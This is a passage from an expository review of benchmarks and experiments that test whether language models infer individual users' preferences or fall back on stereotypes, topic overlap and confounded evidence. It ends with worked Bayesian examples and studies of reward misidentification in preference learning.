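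A positive A does not show that the model has learned an individual's taste. If nearly everyone prefers well-lined coats, a user's ratings will show that lined coats score higher, and scrambling will destroy this information along with anything particular to the user. PerRecBench, introduced in *Can Large Language Models Understand Preferences in Personalized Recommendation?* (2025), deals with this problem by comparing people who bought the same item at around the same time. It subtracts each person's average rating from their rating of the item, and the model must then rank the people by how much they liked it. The model cannot work out the right order from the item's quality or from how generously each person usually rates.

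An average near zero is also hard to interpret, because the pairing may help a model with some users and mislead it with others. The shuffle is incomplete too, leaving about a third of the ratings unchanged, partly because many items have the same rating.

Gupta also tested Mem0, a system that turns a history into written memories. On Coat, replacing the full history with these memories increased the error by 0.084 stars for Qwen3-4B and 0.149 for Phi-4, although both models still did better than with no history. A developer who tested only the memories and no history would see an improvement and miss the loss of information relative to the full history.

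Both audits are recent preprints on small models. Romanova and colleagues' largest model has 3 billion parameters. Gupta's two models have 4 billion and 14 billion, and both were compressed to save memory. Gupta published the test plan and code before running the main evaluation, which reduces the risk of selective reporting. We can't tell from either audit how a frontier model would respond to the same controls.

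### Shopping histories in APeB

*APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies similar controls to larger models. It contains 5,648 shopping sessions from a platform that combines videos, livestreams and a shop. In each session, the user searched, looked at many products and bought one within 30 minutes. The model receives the search, some of the user's earlier activity and about 14 products the user viewed, and must identify the purchase. At least nine of the rejected products are in the same category as the purchase.

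This makes the task difficult. GPT-5.2 ranked the purchase first in 25.6% of sessions when given a vague early search such as "campus ootd" (outfit of the day), but in 95.9% when random products replaced the ones the user had viewed. People ranked the purchase first in 34% of a sample of 100 sessions, compared with 25% for GPT-5.2.

Removing the history lowered GPT-5.2's score slightly, from 25.6% to 23.8% with vague searches and from 37.4% to 33.4% with the more specific searches that users typed later. UniSAR, a recommender trained on purchase records, fell from 25.9% to 14.1% with vague searches. If UniSAR lost its histories only at test time, that may have exaggerated some of its larger drop, an effect that Romanova and colleagues measured.

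Yang and colleagues also shuffled the histories in 500 sessions. The share of purchases that the model ranked first fell from 24.2% to 21.9% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 22.7% to 20.5% for Qwen3-235B. They conclude that the models depend on coherent evidence about the user, but they don't explain what they shuffled. Changing the order of the records would test whether the sequence matters, while exchanging records between users would be closer to a wrong-user control. The drops are also small, about 11 sessions out of 500 for each model.

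The other experiment replaces the history with one of the same length from a different user. The models compare the purchased product with each rejected product separately, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Own history | Another user's history | Search only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 83.1% | 68.1% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 67.7% | 68.3% |

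Yang and colleagues ran this test to find out whether models had memorized which products go with which searches, in which case the history should make little difference. The results are good evidence against memorization, and also show that longer prompts alone don't help. Yang and colleagues interpret the results more broadly as showing that performance depends on the matching user's context.

The topic objection applies here because the replacement history matches the user's own only in length. Someone looking for a moisturizer may have dozens of skincare records, while the stranger's history may be full of phone cases. The objection is weaker than it was for news, where the topic is practically the answer. Most of the rejected products in APeB share the purchase's category, so knowing that the user buys skincare would rarely identify the right one. With a stranger's history, the models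 score at most 2.7 points lower than with the search alone. The gap of 11 to 15 points between the two histories therefore comes mostly from the user's own records helping, whereas in the news experiment it came mostly from the stranger's records hurting.

That benefit may come from details such as a favourite brand, a usual price or a skin type, and the records of another shopper with the same habits might be equally useful. Testing this would require replacing the history with one from someone who buys similar products. The purchase is also imperfect evidence of preference because, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, it depends on what the platform displayed and what was in stock.

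### Two explanations, the same drop in score

None of these controls shows which attribute the model used to explain a user's choices. The guest who books quiet, independent hotels might also have given low ratings to some noisy chain hotels. One model could infer that she likes quiet, and another that she likes independent hotels. Removing her history takes away the evidence for both explanations, and replacing it with the history of someone who enjoys big hotels on busy streets misleads both models in the same way.

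Scrambling her ratings doesn't separate the explanations either. The quiet hotels and the independent hotels in her history are the same hotels, so the two groups have the same average rating after any reshuffling. If the hotels in the test follow the same pattern, the two models can score identically under every control. A large drop in scores would show that her history matters, or that the pairing of hotels and ratings matters, but a researcher has to vary quietness and ownership separately to find out which attribute the model used.

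## Stereotypes and topic overlap as substitutes for inference

A model can depend on the user's own history without inferring what that user wants. It may use the history to work out what kind of person the user is, then give an answer that suits such people. Or it may find the part of the history most similar to the new request and repeat the preference it finds there. Researchers can't distinguish either shortcut from inference by removing or swapping the history, so they have looked for questions on which the shortcut gives a wrong answer or none.

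### Preferences that fit the group and preferences that don't

PersonaMem-v2 contains the most direct test of guessing from group membership. GPT-5 is given a simulated person's background and writes a preference for them. To check whether the preference is stereotypical, Jiang and colleagues then show GPT-5 the preference alone and ask it to guess who would hold it. The preference counts as stereotypical if the guess is close to the actual persona and anti-stereotypical if the guess contradicts it. The labels therefore reflect GPT-5's associations, which may not match how common a preference is in any country or age group. This is acceptable for testing whether a model relies on stereotypes, though a model from another company may have different ones.

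Averaged over six OpenAI models and both history lengths, accuracy was 48.9% for stereotypical preferences, 41.6% for neutral ones and 33.0% for anti-stereotypical ones. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on population priors rather than on the individual's behaviour. This is probably too strong, because a model that used only population priors would get very few anti-stereotypical questions right, at least when one of the wrong replies fits the stereotype. The scores look more like the result of using both, with the priors raising accuracy when they agree with evidence from the user's behaviour and lowering it when they don't.

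The three sets also contain different preferences, which may explain some of the gap. For example, GPT-5 may write clearer hints about jollof rice than about Nordic noir. A tighter comparison would change only the person and keep the preference and conversation the same, so that the same email about jollof rice appears in a Nigerian user's history and in a Norwegian user's.

PersonaMem-v2's no-history filter doesn't prevent models from guessing preferences from stereotypes, because the history can reveal the user's demographic group. A user who wants help with a message to relatives in Lagos has given the model a good idea of their background, so it can guess their taste in food before they mention any.

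*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) reports a stricter version of this check. Its benchmark, KnowAct, uses 1,000 preferences from 50 PersonaMem-v2 personas. GPT-5 wrote a direct question about each preference, such as which style of multi-course dining the user enjoys (the answer is kaiseki, a Japanese style). Without any history, Claude 4.6 Sonnet answered 0.4% correctly, Gemini 3.1 Flash 2.2%, GPT-4o 2.3% and GPT-4o-mini 2.7%. GPT-4o-mini got 1.2% of the anti-stereotypical questions right. The pass rate was highest, at 9.0%, on questions about therapy and emotions, where a sympathetic guess sometimes matches the answer.

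Feng and colleagues conclude that a model can't answer these questions from prior knowledge or by guessing. This holds for a model that knows nothing about the user, but the test doesn't cover guessing from the user's group. A model that knew only that the user was Japanese might well name kaiseki. The scores are also suspiciously low for guesses. Some questions need only a yes or no, such as whether the user enjoys virtual-reality games, which the user does. A model that always said yes would get such questions right, so the four models probably declined to guess. They may be more willing to guess when given a history. A better control would supply the user's age, nationality and occupation, but none of the conversations.

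### Predicting a person from a demographic profile

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, ran a control of that kind using the answers of real people. They sampled 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey and had seven models predict each person's answers to 55 multiple-choice questions. Depending on the condition, the models received no information about the person; a profile with the person's age, education, occupation, continent, socioeconomic status and immigration status; or a conversation between the person and a chatbot about careers or investments.

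The measure of accuracy is the correlation between the predicted and actual answers of each person, averaged over everyone. Zhong and colleagues also measure how often a model places someone closer to the typical member of their group than that person really is. They call this the homogenization rate, and it is the share of people for whom

‖m_u − c_g‖ < ‖h_u − c_g‖.

Here m_u is the model's set of predicted answers for person u, h_u is the person's own set of answers, and c_g is the set of median answers to each question in the person's demographic group. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the model's predictions with the answers of another member of the same group, the rate was about 50%.

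| Model | Accuracy: no information → profile | Accuracy: dialogue (careers, investments) | Homogenization: profile → dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 → 0.617 | 0.603, 0.595 | 83.2% → 71.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 → 0.613 | 0.539, 0.574 | 80.8% → 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 → 0.606 | 0.532, 0.532 | 79.8% → 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 → 0.550 | 0.593, 0.577 | 69.4% → 46.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 → 0.614 | 0.575, 0.587 | 66.9% → 52.4% |
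| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 → 0.605 | 0.527, 0.552 | 55.3% → 43.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 → 0.494 | 0.486, 0.500 | 28.0% → 19.5% |

The profile made five of the seven models more accurate. To check whether these five were using each person's actual group, Zhong and colleagues shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and recalculated the homogenization rate. For all five, the rate with the real labels was higher than chance would explain on every demographic attribute. The models were evidently shifting their predictions toward each person's own group, not just toward an overall average.

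Zhong and colleagues conclude that most models replace the individual with a demographic prototype. That describes the predictions well, but it's less clear that this is a fault. The profile contains nothing to distinguish one 45-year-old graduate from another with the same six attributes. A model that always answered with the group's median would have a homogenization rate of nearly 100%, but it would be hard to predict much more accurately from so little information. The evidence of a fault is stronger for Qwen2.5-7B, because the profile moved its predictions toward the group and made them less accurate.

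The dialogues should be a better test, since a conversation can contain evidence about the individual. Homogenization fell for all seven models, from an average of 66.2% to 43.8%, which Zhong and colleagues interpret as a partial reversal of stereotyping. But the five models that had gained from the profile were all less accurate with the dialogues than with the profile, and GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3 did worse than with no information about the person. Their predictions became less typical of the group but no more accurate for the individual. One likely reason is that GPT-5 wrote the user's side of each conversation from the demographic profile, so the personal details are mostly invented and may not fit the respondent's values.

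Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparison with 80 real conversations between people and chatbots. Three of the four models' predictions moved clearly away from the group's typical answers. Using real conversations avoids the problem of invented details, but the comparison measures only distance from the group, so we don't know whether the predictions were any closer to what these users believe.

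### Claims about the user that nothing supports

A group-based guess can also appear in a model's writing, where nobody has asked a question with a right answer. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, built MirageBench to measure this. A model receives exactly three facts about a user and then performs six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift, writing a dating profile or describing the user's apartment. Suppose the facts are that the user is a software engineer, went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat that knocked over a coffee. Claude Opus 4.7 then judges every claim the model makes about the user:

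- **Grounded.** The claim restates one of the facts, such as that the user climbs.
- **Reasonable.** It takes a single common-sense step from them, such as that a chalk bag would be a useful gift.
- **Stereotype.** It relies on what people of this type are supposedly like, such as that an engineer's apartment must be modern and functional.
- **Fabricated.** It has no basis at all, such as that the apartment has warm lighting and a few plants.

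Sun and colleagues count both stereotypes and fabrications as over-inference. Across 12 models and 143,616 claims, the average over-inference rate was 41.6%, ranging from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B. Stereotypes made up 10.5% of all claims and fabrications 31.1%, so stereotypes accounted for about a quarter of the unsupported claims.

The rate depends heavily on the task. It was 27.0% for the birthday gift and 57.8% for the apartment, where stereotypes alone made up 19.8% of the claims. For a letter of recommendation, 40.4% of the claims were fabrications, because such letters normally describe achievements and the model had been given none. People would also have to invent something to complete some of these tasks. When Sun and colleagues instead had the models list what they could infer from the three facts and link each inference to the evidence, the judge found only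 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect. The models can mostly identify what the facts support, but some of the tasks push them to go further, so the rate may be far below 41.6% for ordinary requests.

Models over-inferred 44.8% of claims about stereotypical personas, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga, compared with 37.0% of claims about counter-stereotypical ones, such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting. All 12 models showed a gap in this direction. Models may associate a familiar combination of facts with a type of person and add many details that fit that type, whereas an unusual combination gives them less to add.

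MirageBench and PersonaMem-v2 can score the same guess in opposite ways. The MirageBench judge is given the persona's full profile, but it marks even a true claim as unsupported if the claim doesn't follow from the three facts. On PersonaMem-v2, a model gets full marks for a correct answer even if it based the answer on the user's nationality. The MirageBench rule is closer to what a test of inference needs, although it requires a judge to decide what counts as one reasonable step. A human annotator who had not seen the judge's labels agreed with them on 89.8% of 400 sampled claims.

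### What an anti-stereotypical question leaves in place

A question about a stereotypical preference is confounded because the user's group and the evidence in their interaction history favour the same answer. In an anti-stereotypical question, the two favour different answers, which makes it a conflict query for group membership. A model that answers correctly probably did not rely on the group alone, but other correlates can still lead it to the right answer because the question removes only this one confound.

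PersonaMem-v2 includes a Nigerian persona who likes Nordic noir. Suppose this user once asked the chatbot to translate a message about a Danish detective series, and now wants something to watch. The correct reply suggests a Swedish crime drama. A model can choose it because both texts are about Scandinavian television. It doesn't need to know what the user enjoys about these programmes, which could be the slow pace, the bleak landscapes or the flawed detectives.

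The same persona also likes Scandinavian-inspired design. A model that wrote "fond of all things Scandinavian" in its notes would probably get both questions right. It would avoid a stereotype about Nigerians but rely on a crude generalization about this user. A model might also recommend Nordic noir correctly just because it is popular in many countries, without using the user's nationality or the translated message. The filter catches only some of the questions that can be answered in these ways.

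Finding out more would require questions in which the remaining cues point to different answers. For example, a choice between a slow, bleak Korean thriller and a cheerful Danish comedy would separate a taste for the mood from a taste for the region. PersonaMem-v2's labels don't require its questions to separate cues this way, so a high score on anti-stereotypical preferences would show that a model can override a stereotype, but not how it interpreted the preference.

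### When the evidence doesn't resemble the request

Most memory systems use topic overlap by design, since they search the history for text similar to the new request. KnowAct shows what this can miss by pairing each direct question about a preference with a request that doesn't mention the preference but for which it matters. For example, the direct question might be whether the user has seasonal allergies, and the request might be for a location and packing list for a spring picnic. GPT-5 acts as the judge and passes an answer to the request if it reflects the preference better than the tested model's answer without memory. Even the best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet with the full history, used only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall.

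The direct question about allergies, unlike the picnic request, resembles the conversation in which the user mentioned them. To see how much this resemblance matters, Feng and colleagues examined 722 cases in which the memory system Mem0 recalled a preference but did not act on it. They first added the original conversation to the prompt. If that failed, they added a single sentence stating the preference.

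| How the user expressed the preference | Fixed by adding the conversation | Fixed only by stating the preference | Not fixed by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 48.7% | 34.8% | 16.5% |
| Mentioned during another task | 11.3% | 69.6% | 19.0% |
| Revealed by behaviour | 24.9% | 60.9% | 14.2% |

When users had stated a preference, nearly half of the failures occurred because the search did not retrieve the stored memory. When users had only implied a preference, the model more often had trouble interpreting the conversation, even when it had the text. Better search would therefore help most with stated preferences, which require the least inference.

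Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2026), a different team from PersonaMem's, designed *VIBE-Bench* to remove topic overlap altogether. The evidence and the request concern different subjects, and the history's measured similarity to both the request and the right response is close to zero. The benchmark has 3,504 simulated people with two to four past conversations each, and a test set of 128 that the team checked by hand.

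In the main task, the conversations reveal a personality trait from the standard Big Five model (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). For example, a user might describe how carefully she plans the rota at work, then write to the chatbot in distress after a quarrel with her sister. The model should infer that she is highly conscientious, choose a way of handling emotions that the benchmark links to that trait, and write supportive advice that uses it.

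The other task is based on Holland's theory of vocational interests, which divides both occupations and interests into six types. The model must work out which type the user's job belongs to and decide whether it matches the user's leisure activities. Half of the cases match, so random guessing would score 50%.

The table gives accuracy averaged over six models for each method.

| What the model uses | Right emotional strategy | Job and interests match |
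|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 21.5% | 50.0% |
| Full history | 18.4% | 60.8% |
| Summary of the history | 24.2% | 62.2% |
| Passages retrieved by matching words | 21.5% | 55.5% |
| Passages retrieved by meaning | 22.7% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the task | 18.0% | 84.0% |

On emotional strategies, no method does much better than ignoring the user. The largest gain is 2.7 points, or between three and four of the 128 test items. Retrieval adds little on either task, as we would expect when no passage resembles the request. Fine-tuning helps a great deal with jobs, even though none of the test occupations appeared in training. With the advice, it made the models' wording much closer to the reference answers while their choice of strategy got slightly worse. (The fine-tuned models were a partly different and generally smaller set, so that row is only roughly comparable.)

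Two models trained to identify the personality trait from the conversations were right more than 96% of the time, so a well-hidden trait doesn't explain the failures. But when Jiang and colleagues supplied the trait to two fine-tuned models, the models' accuracy in identifying the preferred strategy rose only from 18–19% to 21–22%. Both scored 100% when the history stated that strategy outright. The models lacked the benchmark's link between traits and strategies and its way of choosing a strategy to suit the particular event.

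This makes the answer key very important, but it is the weakest part of the benchmark. It relies on research into how personality and emotional strategies go together on average. If conscientious people tend to use a strategy, the key treats it as suitable for a particular conscientious user. She may be an exception, or she may want different advice, perhaps because her usual way of coping hasn't worked. A model that infers her personality perfectly and then suggests something more useful to her would be marked wrong. As a test of preference inference, VIBE-Bench replaces one shortcut with another, because a model has to judge her by what people with her personality tend to do to get the right answer.

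Jiang and colleagues describe the links between personality and advice as regularities in a population, not truths about an individual, and say that they should never override what a user has stated or shown. They defend using the links as weak priors when the user has given no relevant evidence. On that view, the low scores are useful evidence that current methods don't readily learn these general links, but they provide little evidence about whether a model could infer what a particular user wants.

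A test can avoid topic overlap without relying on averages across people if it uses two topics connected by something specific to the user. For example, a question in the original PersonaMem connects yoga and meals through the user's own liking for a fixed schedule.

### Preferences that match the topic but not the request

Topic overlap can also lead a model to use a preference when it shouldn't. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help them fall asleep. The preference and the request both concern things to listen to, so a memory system retrieves the preference and the assistant recommends energetic tracks. The request is a conflict query for topic overlap, because the most similar memory leads to the wrong answer.

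RPEval, a benchmark by Feng and colleagues, tests whether a model can judge how much a preference should influence its answer to a request. The model labels each pair of a preference and a request "ignore" if the preference is irrelevant, "support" if the answer should include some suggestions based on it alongside general ones, or "dominate" if it should determine the answer. To create the pairs, they started with an everyday request and then generated preferences to fit each label. The test set has 953 pairs, and the prompt explicitly tells models to consider whether a preference applies.

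| | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |

Humans recognized 86% of the irrelevant preferences, while the best model recognized 38%. Choosing among the labels at random would get about a third right, so the other three models were clearly biased toward using whatever preference they were given. When given three to eight irrelevant preferences at once, humans dismissed all of them in 75% of cases, the best model in 12%, and GPT-5 in none.

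Feng and colleagues report that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences, and suggest the reason is that these models pay closer attention to everything in the prompt. Scores do fall from DeepSeek-V3 to GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, but Qwen2.5-7B, by far the weakest of the four, scores lowest. Four models from three developers are too few to establish a trend. The safer conclusion is that greater capability did not solve the problem.

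These errors are the opposite of those on PrefEval, where models overlooked a relevant preference until reminded to use it. A model that applied every preference it found would do well on PrefEval but fail every "ignore" item on RPEval, so neither score is very informative without the other.

Feng and colleagues address this by having the model consider what the user would have typed if they wanted the preference applied. Someone who wanted a strong rhythm would be unlikely to ask for something to fall asleep to, so that request is evidence against using the preference. The method improved accuracy by about 35% and fixed nearly 80% of a set of bad responses from a commercial assistant. It works partly because the model no longer treats similarity between a memory and a request as proof that the memory is relevant.

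CUPID, a 2025 benchmark, tests preferences that apply only in some contexts. Such a preference can be relevant to the topic of a request and still not apply to it. The hotel guest might want quiet when she travels for work and a lively place when she is with friends. All her bookings are about hotels, so a model can't use topic overlap to decide which ones to follow. If it averages over them, it may infer that she has no preference about noise, even though she has a strong one on every trip.

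### When the group average is the best guess

Group averages can still be useful to an assistant. Suppose it knows only that a guest is travelling for work, and that 70% of such guests prefer a quiet room. If it recommends quiet rooms to all of them, it will be right 70% of the time, and no other strategy using the same information would be right more often. The gains from demographic profiles in the World Values Survey experiment are evidence that such guesses can improve predictions, even if they also make people look more typical than they are.

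The guess becomes a mistake when the assistant keeps it despite evidence about the individual. If this guest has chosen the lively hotel over the quiet one on each of her last five work trips, other guests' preferences should matter very little.

The 16-point gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical preferences on PersonaMem-v2 shows that the models use group membership, but not that they use it too much. Even an ideal reasoner would show a gap if the hints were weak, because a sensible prior helps with typical users and hurts with unusual ones. The benchmark also gives every persona preferences that run against the stereotype, so group membership may be a worse guide there than it is among real people. To tell whether the models rely on it too much, we would need to know whether the gap closes as the evidence about the individual gets stronger.

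KnowAct allows a rough check because it presents each preference in three ways and uses the same direct question each time. The table gives the percentage of neutral and anti-stereotypical preferences that models recalled correctly with the full history in the prompt.

| How the user expressed the preference | Claude 4.6 Sonnet: neutral, anti-stereotypical | Gemini 3.1 Flash: neutral, anti-stereotypical | GPT-4o: neutral, anti-stereotypical |
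|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 99.6, 99.2 | 99.6, 99.6 | 98.1, 99.2 |
| Revealed by behaviour | 84.0, 81.3 | 87.2, 79.4 | 67.3, 62.3 |
| Mentioned during another task | 56.4, 49.6 | 67.3, 55.6 | 41.2, 38.1 |

When the user states the preference, the models recall anti-stereotypical preferences about as well as neutral ones. When the evidence is weaker, they score 3 to 12 points lower on anti-stereotypical preferences. We would expect this pattern if the models had a stereotype-based prior that strong evidence overrides. The pattern isn't conclusive, since scores near 100% leave no room for a gap, and the two kinds of preference may differ in other ways.

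Feng and colleagues also compare how often systems act on the preferences they recall. When GPT-4o-mini read the full history, it acted on a larger share of the stereotypical preferences it recalled than of the anti-stereotypical ones. Systems with a separate memory showed the opposite pattern, and the researchers suggest that retrieved memories override the model's priors. But GPT-4o-mini recalled so little that its figures are unreliable. Of the 252 anti-stereotypical preferences, it recalled about nine that users had mentioned during another task and about ten that they had revealed through behaviour. It acted on one of those roughly 19, and these two conditions make up two-thirds of its average.

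A small experiment in MirageBench provides the clearest case of models keeping a guess after the evidence contradicts it. Sun and colleagues had models keep profiles of two simulated users over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125. In the second round, it recorded that one user had an "urban professional lifestyle". In the seventh, the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time, but the entry stayed in the profile. Sun and colleagues found no case in which any model withdrew an inference because a later conversation contradicted it. The prompt told the models to keep earlier attributes, which explains some of this persistence. A fairer test would let the model revise its profile, show it the user's own choices one at a time, and count how many it sees before it abandons the answer typical of the user's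 group.

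## Why some histories cannot show the reason for a choice

A guest who always books quiet, independently owned hotels may be choosing them for the quiet or for the ownership. The booking record fits both explanations, and removing, swapping or scrambling it doesn't tell us which is right. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and a more capable language model couldn't solve it from the same record either. A simple model of choice shows how much the bookings can reveal.

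### Two weights and one sum

Suppose the guest is comparing hotels A and B. She gives quiet a weight w_q and independent ownership a weight w_o, and the probability that she chooses A is

P(A over B) = σ(w_q Δq + w_o Δo), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Δq is 1 if only A is quiet, −1 if only B is quiet, and 0 if both or neither are quiet. Δo does the same for ownership. The function σ turns any number into a probability. For example, 0 becomes 50% and 2.2 becomes about 90%. Using probabilities allows for the occasional booking that goes against her preference, perhaps because she was in a hurry. Economists call this formula a logit model, and people who train reward models call it the Bradley–Terry model.

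In her history, the alternative to a quiet independent hotel was always a noisy chain hotel. Δq and Δo are then both 1, and the formula reduces to σ(w_q + w_o). If she picks the quiet independent hotel 90% of the time, we learn that her two weights add up to about 2.2, but not how that total divides between them. These four guests would all produce the same kind of record:

| Weight on quiet, weight on independent ownership | Picks a quiet independent over a noisy chain | Picks a quiet chain over a noisy independent |
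|---|---|---|
| 2.2, 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 0, 2.2 | 90% | 10% |
| 1.1, 1.1 | 90% | 50% |
| 4.4, −2.2 | 90% | 99.9% |

The last guest dislikes independent hotels, but she cares so much about quiet that her bookings don't show it. With thousands of similar bookings, we could estimate the sum of her weights precisely and still know nothing about the difference between them. We need that difference to predict whether she would choose the quiet company-owned flat or the noisy one rented from its owner.

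### How much each booking counts

We can use Bayes' rule to measure the evidence for just two hypotheses: she wants quiet and doesn't care about ownership, or she wants independent ownership and doesn't care about noise. We assume that under either one, her choices follow the true reason 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a booking is its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second.

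When she picks a quiet independent hotel over a noisy chain, the ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1. Fifty such bookings multiply to 1⁵⁰, which is still 1. Even her lapses tell us nothing, since booking the noisy chain has a probability of 10% under both hypotheses. But if she picks a quiet chain hotel over a noisy independent one, the ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9. A second choice of this kind takes even odds to 81 to 1 in favour of quiet, or a probability of about 99%. (This assumes that the two choices are separate pieces of evidence. If her employer made both bookings at the same chain, they should count as one at most.)

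A choice in which only one attribute varies is weaker evidence. Suppose both hotels are quiet and she picks the chain over the independent hotel. Someone who only wants quiet would do this half the time, and someone who wants independent ownership would do it 10% of the time, so the choice favours quiet by 5 to 1. If she picks the independent hotel instead, the probabilities are 50% and 90%, which favours ownership by only 1.8 to 1.

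These ratios multiply the model's starting odds. Suppose its population prior is 99 to 1 that a guest like this cares about quiet and not about who owns the building. After fifty confounded bookings, the odds are still 99 to 1. The model will recommend the quiet flat with great confidence, and it will be right if she is a typical guest, but that confidence comes entirely from its prior about other people. If she is the exception, two choices of a noisy independent hotel over a quiet chain only reduce the odds to 99 to 81, or about 1.2 to 1, still in favour of quiet. A third such choice shifts them to about 7 to 1 in favour of ownership.

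A no-history control may not detect this use of the prior, because the model still needs the bookings to infer that she cares about quiet, ownership or both. It then uses its prior to choose among those three explanations.

People reason in a similar way. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who orders a boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich. If it is the only box with an eggplant sandwich, she probably likes eggplant. If it is also the only box with a cookie, an observer who believes that more people like cookies than eggplant may decide that she wanted the cookie. That is a sensible guess, but her lunch is not evidence that she prefers cookies to eggplant, because the two come together, like quiet and ownership in the hotels.

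### What else was on offer

The same calculation shows why we can infer little from a choice without knowing the alternatives. A booking in a town with only independent hotels has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence that the user prefers them. *Evaluating the Inverse Decision-Making Approach to Preference Learning* gives the example of a friend who went to see a comedy. Whether we can infer that he likes comedies in general depends partly on what else was playing.

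Very young children seem to consider which options were available when they infer a preference from someone's choices. *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People* (Kushnir, Xu and Wellman, 2010) describes experiments in which children watched someone take five toys of one type from a box. Preschoolers and 20-month-olds inferred that the person preferred that type only when the five toys didn't match the mix in the box. Consistently picking the same type or paying happy attention to the toys was not enough. The toddlers saw boxes in which the chosen type made up either 18% or 82% of the toys, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others*.

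If a person picks five toys from a large box without looking, the chance that all five are the common type is 0.82⁵, or about 37%. The chance that all five are the rare type is 0.18⁵, or about 1 in 5,300. A person who wanted the type they picked would take five of it from either box. Picking five of the same type is therefore weak evidence of a preference when that type is common and very strong evidence when it is rare. *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) found that a simple choice model from economics matches the inferences children make from this kind of statistical information.

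Jern and colleagues tested a model of this type on adults. It adds up how much the person values each item in an option, predicts choices with the logit formula, and uses Bayes' rule to infer the values from the choice. In a worked example, each item is worth either 1 or 2 to the person, and the observer initially thinks there is a 40% chance that item X is worth 2, so its expected value is 1.40. The table shows how four choices change that estimate.

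| The person chose | Instead of | Expected value of X afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| X and A | X and B | 1.40 |
| X and A | B | 1.45 |
| X | A | 1.51 |
| X | A or B | 1.56 |

When both options contain item X, the choice gives no evidence of how much the person likes X. When the chosen option contains both X and A, the person may have wanted A, or simply more items, so the estimate of how much they like X rises less than when they choose X alone. The estimate rises further if they also turn down a second alternative.

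Eighty-five students then ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for X. For choices between bags of candy, the model's ranking almost matched the students' average ranking, with a correlation of 0.98. For choices between sets of electric shocks, the correlation was 0.90 or 0.93, depending on the version of the model. Jern and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that scores each choice only by how probable it would be if the person liked X best. Its correlation with the students' ranking of the candy choices was −0.51, mainly because the rule ignores other explanations for a choice. For example, it gives full credit to a choice of X even when X was the only option.

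A language model that reads "booked the Harbour Inn" and concludes that the guest likes independent hotels makes the mistake of inferring a preference without considering the options the guest rejected. Often it can't consider them, because many interaction histories don't list them. LaMP's profiles, for example, leave out the films and products that users passed over.

### How a test can miss the problem

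Researchers normally test a model on items they held back, and these usually come from the same source as the history. If the guest's past bookings were all quiet and independent, her next one probably will be too, and a model that has inferred the wrong reason will still predict it correctly.

The correlation doesn't have to be perfect for this to happen. Suppose a test has 100 items, and on 90 of them the spurious correlate favours the same answer as the true preference. A model that uses only the correlate scores 90%. It gets the other ten wrong, but nobody will notice unless they score those ten separately. A model that scores 95% might still be choosing at random between two answers on those ten.

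Scoring predictions against users' real choices narrows the gap between a model that predicts from the preference and one that predicts from its correlate. If people follow their preference 90% of the time, the first model scores 90%. If the correlate matches the preference 90% of the time, the second scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. An eight-point gap could easily look like ordinary variation in quality, even though the second model has misidentified every user's preference.

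Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, measured the effect with reward models that judge text. They scored answers by a fixed rule that weighted truthfulness at 25% and instruction-following at 75%, then trained models on comparisons in which the two qualities were correlated to different degrees. They used one test set with the same correlation as the training data and another with a negative correlation, where more truthful answers tended to follow instructions less well.

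| Correlation in training | Accuracy with the same correlation | Accuracy with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

As the training correlation rises, the ordinary test score falls by less than two points, which few people would worry about, but accuracy on the other test falls by almost seven. In the full dataset from which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar drew these comparisons, the correlation between the two qualities is 0.63, so the third row is close to the result of using the dataset unmodified.

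### Robots that learned the wrong reward

Reward learning provides the clearest demonstrations because researchers can watch how a machine acts on what it has learned. The main early study, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), trained small neural networks on 52,326 comparisons between simulated robot movements. A known reward function determined which movement was better. A robot then learned to maximize the network's reward.

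| Task | Network's accuracy on held-out comparisons | Robot's success with the learned reward | Robot's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

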